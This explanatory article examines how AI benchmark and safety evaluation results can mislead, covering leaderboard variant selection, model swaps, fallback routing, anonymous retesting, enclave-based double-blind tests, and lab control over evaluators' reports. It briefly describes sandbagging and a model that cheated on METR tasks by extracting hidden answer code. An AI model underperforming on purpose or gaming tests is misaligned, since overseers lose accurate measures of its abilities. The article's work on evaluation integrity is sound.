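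Arena already has the records needed to count how many variants a lab tested, but that count can show only the maximum that luck added to the best score. In the earlier example, with 27 variants and a chance error of 10 points, luck added 20 points if the variants were identical and only 9 if their true scores varied by about 20 points.

Publishing all the scores without the variants' names would show whether the variants were identical or different, because identical variants have scores closer together. Readers could then use the statistical corrections that need the losing scores. But the list must be attached to the lab's released model so that readers know which lab the scores belong to. Rivals would learn a little about how much the lab's variants differ, but not what the lab had changed.

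On a fixed hidden test, though, publishing every score immediately gives developers the detailed feedback that the Ladder is meant to withhold. The evaluator can avoid this by delaying publication until it has retired the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation brings out a new version of its test roughly once a year, so the delay needn't be long. The evaluator could then publish the names as well. As with code names, the delay should start when the test ends, not at release.

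A delayed record comes too late for someone choosing a model in the week of its launch, when a count of attempts is most useful. The count and the delayed record work well together, and clinical trial registers similarly combine an early public entry with later results. For a voting site, the best arrangement would be to print the count with the score on launch day and publish the other variants' overall scores a few months after their tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published score come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked questions and the remaining uncertainty. That trail should also include the number of attempts.

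## Making sure the tested model is the released model

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the version in second place on Chatbot Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to voters. The weights Meta published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were for a different version. Limiting the number of test attempts would not have helped, because testing the wrong model even once can mislead buyers.

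LMArena responded on 8 April in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It published more than 2,000 battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the site so it could be scored separately. It also said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy was not what it expected from labs, and promised to update the policy. This suggests that the old rules did not clearly forbid what Meta did.

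Other people had trouble reproducing Llama 4's published results. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, attributed this to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Cloud services run the same weights in different ways, which could explain some of the gaps but not the Arena score, which came from a different version of the model.

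The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". A longer quotation in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving Meta and had other complaints about the company, so he was not a neutral witness. But his account is consistent with LMArena's, and it describes the problem as affecting more than one voting site.

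Using different models for different benchmarks can mislead even if every score is accurate. Suppose one variant scores 90 on a coding test and 70 on a writing test, and another scores 70 and 90. A lab that publishes 90 for both tests is advertising a combination of scores that neither variant achieved.

### What Arena's identity rules can catch

Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 allow a model to be listed before its general release if visitors can already chat with it on the site. Arena attaches conditions to these early listings that are meant to ensure the public later gets the same model.

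| Condition | What it helps with | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release | Gives Arena grounds to act against a lab that knowingly swaps models | Detects nothing by itself, and the lab's plans may change |
| The lab publicly commits to a release within two weeks of the score | Exposes a model that never comes out and leaves less time for further training | A lab can substitute another version in a day |
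| Arena has access for at least 30 days | Lets Arena repeat the test | The model may change after that, and the rule doesn't require it to stay the same until then |
| Arena removes a model that differs from the tested version until it has retested it | Replaces the wrong score | Someone has to notice the difference first |

The written confirmation is similar to the statements that financial auditors collect from a company's management. Its main value is that a lab can no longer claim, as Meta could, that it understood the policy differently.

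These conditions leave a gap, because written confirmation is required only for early listings. A lab that tests a model under a code name and then releases it in the ordinary way doesn't have to provide it. In that case, Arena relies on the "preliminary" mark and on new votes for the public model.

Votes cast after release measure the released model, but if Arena pools them with votes on the tested version, the score combines results from two models. Suppose the tested version has a true score of 1,450 and the released version 1,400. The pooled score would be about 1,425 after 1,000 votes on each, and still about 1,410 once the released version had 4,000. Arena needs to score the new votes separately if the versions may differ.

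Arena doesn't explain in its rules how it determines that two versions of a model differ, and votes don't reliably reveal small differences unless there are many of them. With 1,000 votes for each version, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 30 points, and Arena would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 44 points. To detect a 10-point difference equally reliably, it would need about 19,000 votes for each version. Two identical copies of a Cohere model once scored 17 points apart, so a modest gap doesn't prove that the released model differs from the tested one.

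### How the same model can behave differently

Even if a lab releases exactly the weights it submitted, customers may get answers that differ from those the evaluator saw. One reason is the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. When Arena tests a public model, it lets the lab choose this prompt. A developer who buys access to the same model may write another prompt and get answers with a different length or tone.

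The way a model is run can also affect its scores. Companies often use quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. Many models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before they reply. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* counts Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as five models, labelled by effort setting and by how refused requests are treated. A headline that reports only the highest of the five scores describes the model at or near its most expensive setting.

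Some services pass requests between models, which is called routing. A fallback is a form of routing in which a second model answers when the first refuses. Fallbacks became a practical problem for evaluators on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards screened prompts for dangerous topics in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Developers who sent requests directly to the model got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

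Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with 64.9 points. Artificial Analysis disclosed in its announcement that Opus 4.8 had stepped in on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Opus 4.8 stepped in on 9% of questions, and the combined score was 53%. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% by itself. If it did as well on the questions it took over, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points.

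How often Fable 5 falls back or refuses depends heavily on the test. On GDPval-AA, a test of real-world office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on 2% of tasks. Vals AI, another evaluator, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Anthropic's average, fewer than 5% of sessions, is little help to someone who works in biology or cybersecurity.

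Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on and one that counted refusals as failures. The score on its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with the fallback to 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about two fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on that test.

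Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 worked on alone from those on which Opus 4.8 stepped in. The pass rate was 22.8% on the first group, 17.6% on the second and 22.0% overall. The reported refusal rate was about 35%, but the three pass rates imply that Opus 4.8 stepped in on only about 15% of tasks, so the figures may not all cover the same tasks. The evaluators had to search for the switches to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic's coding tool recorded them in a separate log and not in the answer.

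Both ways of scoring are defensible. The combined score measures what customers get with the fallback on, and the score that treats refusals as failures measures what they get with it off. Publishing both, as Vals AI did, is better than publishing one, because the gap between them shows buyers how much of the result depends on the second model. A score from Fable 5 without its safeguards would interest a safety evaluator but would measure a version the public can't use.

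### When the model changes after the test

A lab can also change a service after launch without renaming it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes this point about Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic can adjust at any time. Looser safeguards would send fewer questions to Opus 4.8 and change the score, although Fable 5 itself would be the same.

Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 after launch. If the model came back with different safeguards, that could explain why Arena dropped its older votes from four rankings in July.

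Readers can't detect such changes by comparing old and new scores, because evaluators also change their tests. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index in June, but only 62 when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Either the index or the service could have changed. Fable 5.1 initially scored 66 and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 63, but Artificial Analysis later listed them at 53 and 51. Two models are unlikely to get worse by nearly the same amount at once, so the index almost certainly changed before that later listing.

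An evaluator can make the same check deliberately by retesting a few older models whenever a score changes. The check works best with open-weight models stored on the evaluator's own computers, because labs can't update those copies.

### Version identifiers

The simplest safeguard is a label identifying the exact version an evaluator tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that labs have an incentive to swap versions, because the version that does best in an external test may not be the most commercially useful. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would distinguish it from the others without revealing how the lab built it. Publishing the identifiers would let buyers compare them too.

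An identifier for the weights alone would not have been enough for the Fable 5 tests. The identifier would also have needed to change whenever the lab altered the system prompt, safeguards, default effort setting or routing rules. Labs that object because they constantly make small changes, most of which they consider unimportant, could instead publish a dated list of changes so that evaluators know when to retest.

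But the lab assigns the identifier, so it is still only the lab's claim, and a lab could put the same identifier on two different models. The identifier does make honest mistakes easier to find and false statements harder to excuse.

With open-weight models, the evaluator can download the published files and test those, as LMArena belatedly did with Maverick. Anyone can then confirm which files were tested by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if any digit of the weights changes.

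### Retesting through the public service

For a proprietary model, an evaluator can rerun the test after release through the same service that customers use. This catches a swapped model if the swap changed the score enough, as well as accidental differences in settings. Comparing individual answers detects smaller differences than comparing scores.

An evaluator can check whether the released model is the one it tested by giving the public model the same questions and comparing its answers with those saved from the first test. It needs to run the public model at least twice to learn how much variation is normal, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose two runs of the public model differ on 40 of 1,000 questions, but the pre-release model and the public one differ on 120. Chance is not a reasonable explanation for the larger difference, even if both models got exactly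 700 right. The difference still doesn't prove bad faith, because the lab may have fixed a fault in the meantime.

Artificial Analysis (2026) makes a similar comparison for companies that host open-weight models. It runs the official weights itself, following the lab's instructions, and publishes the commands it used. It then compares the results with those from each company's public service, allowing for random variation on both sides, and dates every result. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes how it keeps the settings the same so that any difference comes from the service. Al-Dahle had argued that the trouble with Llama 4 came from cloud services, and this kind of test could have shown how much of it did.

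Nobody outside the lab can check a proprietary model against its official weights, because those weights are secret. The evaluator can only compare the lab's private service with its public one.

### Accounts the lab can't recognise

A retest proves little if the lab knows which requests come from the evaluator, because it could send them to a better model or faster computers than other users get. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an interview with the company's founders, Micah Hill-Smith acknowledged that a private service for testing might not run the same model as the public one.

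The company's answer is what Hill-Smith called a "mystery shopper policy". It registers accounts that don't use its own web domain and uses them to test both ability and speed. It tells the labs that it does this, but not which accounts it uses. Hill-Smith said no lab had objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat.

Under the terms in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis forbids companies to identify its requests and treat them differently. They may not give it a different model or level of quantisation than they advertise, or reserve special computers for it. If it asks, they must confirm which version they are running.

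Artificial Analysis investigates if identical requests from an ordinary account and the company's main account get materially different results. It can then publish the ordinary account's results, remove the company from its rankings or publicly announce what happened. The terms focus on speed measurements, but their ban on substituting another model matters just as much for ability scores.

Anonymous accounts don't help before a model's release, when the lab provides the only access. After release, a lab might still recognise the questions, since the text of many benchmarks is public. A large test can also stand out. Running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 cost about $2,200, and a new customer who spends that much on thousands of exam questions in a day doesn't look like an ordinary developer. To attract less attention, an evaluator can spread the test over several accounts and weeks, mix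 in other requests, or retest with a random sample of the questions.

Testing the released model through an ordinary customer account is still the best check for most rankings. It measures what a customer would get, including the safeguards and routing, and doesn't need the lab's cooperation. To cheat, a lab would have to build a system to detect evaluators and keep its staff from revealing it.

### What the double-blind pilot proved

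Stronger evidence would come from the computer that runs the test. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this approach using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap member of its family. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the pilot as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model.

In one of the two evaluations, AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons. These came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore. PySyft, software developed by the non-profit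 OpenMined, coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, explains that an enclave also guards against a provider that promises to run one program and secretly runs another. This is very similar to a lab submitting one model for testing and releasing another.

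The manufacturer builds secret keys into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. As the computer starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes. Each party requests the signed list, including a fresh number in its request so that nobody can send it an old answer, and compares the hashes with those it expects. It sends its prompts or weights only if they match. The enclave runs the test once both sides have approved the code.

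The lab doesn't want to show all its code, but hidden code might copy the prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting the lab hide parts of the code if those parts use only an approved list of basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can use the network, so the evaluator can approve code it can't fully read.

The pilot fell short of this design in three ways, which Trask and colleagues disclose. Nobody could inspect all the code in Gemini's software or check it against the approved list, because rewriting the software to use only open-source operations was too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. They had to trust that the published hash belonged to the published code.

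The third weakness is that Google's services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against the user, but in this pilot the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested. AVERI had much better protection than if it had sent its prompts to Google in the ordinary way, but it still had to trust Google for part of the proof. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would reduce that dependence.

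The pilot also didn't establish that the Gemini model in the enclave was the one Google's customers use. Google supplied the weights, and Trask and colleagues don't describe a public hash linking them to the commercial service. The pilot was meant to keep each side's material secret. To also prove that the models were the same, the enclave would have to hash the weights and settings, and the public service would have to run in enclaves that gave customers a hash to compare. Even then, a changed hash would show only that something was different, and someone would have to test whether the difference mattered.

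That is a long way off for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor, while leading models need many, and connecting encrypted machines is still future work. Trask and colleagues say the method adds less than 5% to the computing required, citing measurements by the chip's manufacturer, NVIDIA. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle. The approach has advanced since 2024, when OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute tried an earlier version with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

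The public can't judge the model from the pilot. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

For a public ranking, retesting from unrecognised accounts is a better way than this pilot to check that the released model is the one that was tested, and it costs much less. Enclaves are more useful when the questions are too valuable or dangerous to show the lab. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. An enclave could have kept the foundation's puzzles secret, but Anthropic would have had to give up its record of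 the prompts sent to its most closely guarded public model.

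## Safety evaluations: which model is handed over and who may publish

Most safety evaluators want to know what a model can do before the public gets it, so retesting it through an ordinary customer account after release is too late. Before release, they depend on the lab, which may benefit from a low score.

### How a dangerous model can get a low score

To find the limits of a model's abilities, an evaluator tries different prompts, gives the model tools and lets it attempt each task several times, which researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds at one step of a cyberattack on 10% of attempts. An evaluator with time for only one attempt will usually see it fail, but the chance of at least one success is 65% over 10 attempts and 96% over 30. A real attacker can keep trying, so an evaluator who rushes the test can badly underestimate the danger.

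A lab that decides which reports appear can benefit from chance, as with best-of-N selection on a ranking, except that here the lowest score helps the lab. Suppose the lab's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 50% on a danger test, and the model's true score is 55%. One evaluator with 100 tasks has about a 13% chance of measuring less than 50%. If five evaluators each run such a test and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one measures less than 50% is about half. On average, the lowest of the five scores will be about 6 points below the true score.

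Narrow scope has a similar effect, because an evaluator that tests only for cyberattacks won't find a danger in biology. But there can be good reasons for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, the company trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating the work, because few organisations outside the big labs could run such experiments. The reviewers' advice changed the final training process, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Still, because the reviewers were checking the lab's own experiment, they would have found it hard to notice anything the lab had failed to measure.

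A model may also lower its own score by sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose when it detects a test. OpenAI let several evaluators read GPT-5's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, because signs of sandbagging may be visible there. Evaluators of cyber and biological risks tested the model with and without its safeguards, so that refusals didn't hide what it could do.

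### Early checkpoints: the case of o3

OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades labs on safety, that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. The assessors included METR, the American and British government institutes, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

OpenAI has offered outside evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4. It says outside tests guard against blind spots and inform its decisions about releasing a model. A test can inform a release decision only if it finishes in time for the lab to act, and the final version may exist for just a few days before launch. But further training can add abilities the early checkpoint lacked.

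The early version is sometimes the stronger one, as the o3 preview's higher ARC scores showed. Supplying both an early checkpoint and a launch candidate, as OpenAI did for o3, is therefore a sound approach if evaluators have enough time with the second. A quick recheck on 50 new tasks would reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, with its pre-release checkpoints.

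TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for the earlier o1 model. METR wrote that it expected higher scores to be possible "with more elicitation effort", and that testing before release was not enough on its own to manage the risks. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR's remark about elicitation means that its o3 results are best read as a minimum for what the model could do.

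### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. It called them illustrative, so the wording of any particular contract may differ. Under the excerpt on publications, assessors may use their work for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. They also need advance written permission to disclose the company's confidential information.

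Under the contracts, confidential information includes the assessor's own work, the terms of the contract and all output from a "non-public model". A non-public model is any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public by the assessor's proposed publication date. An assessor therefore needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers what its contract says, which makes the published excerpts especially useful.

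OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check facts, and points to reports it has approved, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. But the excerpt doesn't limit why OpenAI may refuse approval, and it sets no deadline for an answer, so OpenAI could block a report by not replying.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different contract, gives researchers more freedom. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Researchers may also publish non-commercial work based on the generally available version of a model, but they still need OpenAI's approval to publish results from other versions.

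The reference to versions and snapshots matters for early checkpoints. Suppose an assessor tests a checkpoint in April and OpenAI releases the finished model in June. The checkpoint is still a non-public model, so the April results remain confidential even though customers can now use a model with the same name. If the assessor repeats the test on the released version, the new results don't come from a non-public model, but the stricter contract would still require OpenAI's approval to publish them.

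### A model that is tested and then shelved

Suppose an assessor finds in March that a model gives substantial help with planning a biological attack, and OpenAI decides in May not to release it. When the assessor proposes to publish in June, the model is still non-public and the results are confidential. Under the stricter contract they stay confidential until the model is released, while under the other they could become public after two years, unless OpenAI can argue that they are a trade secret. The assessor probably can't even say that the test took place, because the contracts also protect information about OpenAI's research and development.

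The test was useful in one respect, since the lab found a danger and kept the model from the public. Publishing the details might also help an attacker. But the public record then covers only the models that the lab judged safe enough to release. It can omit the most alarming results, whereas shelving a variant on Arena usually hides a low score. If a lab has ten models tested and shelves three because they are dangerous, readers see seven reassuring reports and will underestimate how often training produces a dangerous model, and how soon a less careful lab might produce one.

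A shelved model can still do harm, because the lab's staff may use it or someone may steal its weights. A short public record could give the date of the test, the kind of danger and whether the result crossed the lab's threshold, without any detail that would help an attacker. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, an assessor would need permission to publish even that record.

### When the lab has to approve the report

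According to METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought, so METR wasn't limited to a weaker early version.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The estimate for this model was very uncertain because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

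| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. A lab would prefer the 11-hour figure if it wanted a reassuring headline, and might prefer the 270-hour figure if it wanted to advertise its model's abilities. METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement.

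OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions about risk. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

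That legal right could have covered important findings, including METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing the conclusion if those scores were still private.

METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI didn't interfere with this report. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI generally uses its right of approval, because readers see only the reports it approved. An evaluator whose report OpenAI never approved might be unable to say so.

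### How a redaction statement works

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot with better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and the labs decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the labs had no right to approve.

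METR assessed the models each company had at the time, rather than a model about to launch, so its assessment could include models that are never released to the public. This closes part of the gap left by OpenAI's contracts.

At the top of the report, METR states that the labs redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it notes in the text. METR has seen the redacted passages, so it can tell readers whether they matter. If a lab had removed something important, METR would have "qualified" the statement, much as financial auditors qualify an opinion, and readers would know to trust the conclusions less.

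METR acknowledges that it decided for itself which redactions were important, and that the labs removed some interesting supporting details that didn't change the statement. It had a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions because its work depends on good relationships with the labs. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

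The pilot also let any lab withdraw without public notice before the lab approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth lab started and then left. A redaction statement doesn't help, because it covers only the labs that stayed. Requiring evaluators to name every lab that starts an assessment would fix this, though some labs might then refuse to start.

Evaluators can also review a lab's redactions to its own reports. An evaluator who sees the unredacted version can tell whether a redaction hides information that could enable misuse or something that would embarrass the lab, which an ordinary reader can't. METR (2026) reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version, and METR assessed the redaction decisions on four criteria, including their scope.

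### Anthropic's terms and the redacted evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team's six members publish. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access to internal tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can still require redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and fewer rights to publish.

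The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models.

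METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and a table in its report lists important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

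Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated recent growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Without the strongest evidence, outsiders can't judge whether METR was right to choose a figure near the top of the range between 1.4 and 2.

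METR's access let it correct something the public couldn't have corrected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below two.

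Anthropic's right to redact evidence hasn't prevented METR from publishing criticism. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated R&D. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

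### OpenAI's terms in November 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes the same view but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to.

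Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

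Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if one of them behaves deceptively and is never released, the public won't learn of it from Transluce. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than the 2025 contract terms because someone other than the company's managers will know about a serious finding, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

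Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The 2025 excerpt on publications did not include that limit.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an engineer's mistaken remark, but makes it harder to report a problem that only staff know about. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

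On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Because Apollo can discuss the limits publicly, readers will at least know not to treat an inconclusive report as a clean one.

The table compares these arrangements. The last row combines OpenAI's general terms with those Transluce published, and the other assessors' terms may differ.

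| Arrangement | Can the lab block the report? | What it can redact | Delay | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Yes, publication needs written approval | Confidential information, including all results from unreleased versions | No deadline for approval | Mainly models meant for release; more where a test needs it |
| METR's pilot with four labs, early 2026 | No, but a lab could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself | Labs saw a draft one week before publication | Each lab's most capable internal models and private information |
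| Anthropic and METR, autumn 2026 | No | Non-public information | METR published its assessment one week after the work ended | Similar to an employee's |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | No, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request a delay | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |

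METR had the deepest access at Anthropic and also lost the most important evidence to redaction. These are connected because an evaluator that sees only public models has little to keep secret. The amount of text a lab removes is a poor way to rank evaluations, since a complete report on a narrow test can be less informative than a redacted report on the whole company.

### What secrecy protects

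Labs have good reasons to keep some findings private. A detailed report on how a model helped plan an attack could help an attacker, as could a description of a weakness the lab hasn't fixed. Anthropic adds that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive.

The argument about speeding up rivals is strongest in the case where Anthropic used it. If some methods double the speed of AI research, publishing them could make every lab faster, including those with weaker safeguards. But the same evidence would help governments decide whether AI development is moving too quickly, so redacting it also has a serious drawback. Outsiders can't tell how many of Anthropic's redactions were needed to avoid speeding up rivals.

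Confidentiality also encourages labs to cooperate. METR says it's valuable for labs to be able to share technical details with an evaluator that won't pass them on. Outside access is mostly voluntary, and a lab that expected everything to be published would show the evaluator less.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so she thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Other researchers need to see the evidence to find the evaluator's mistakes.

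That objection is convincing for evidence about how to measure risk, but weaker for attack recipes or training methods. A reasonable rule would let a lab remove specific facts but not conclusions, and require it to give the evaluator a reason for each removal. Redactions could also expire. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, and a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge by then.

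*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, and security researchers commonly give software companies the same chance. But a delay with no end date has the same effect as a veto, so the agreement should set a date after which the evaluator can publish even if the lab hasn't fixed the problem.

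### What reporting standards ask for

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Standards do exist for parts of the problem.

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks labs to state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how they tried to get the model's best performance. These details help readers spot the ways of getting a low score described above. For example, if the evaluator tested an early checkpoint with refusals switched on and one attempt per task, the score probably understates the model's abilities.

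STREAM mainly covers how a test worked, while AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions under which the evaluator worked. The two complement each other, because a technically excellent test can still mislead if the lab chose which results were published. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot.

Neither kind of disclosure helps if no report appears. For readers to notice a missing report, the evaluator would have to announce each assessment when it starts, naming the lab and the expected publication date. They could then ask the lab why no report appeared.

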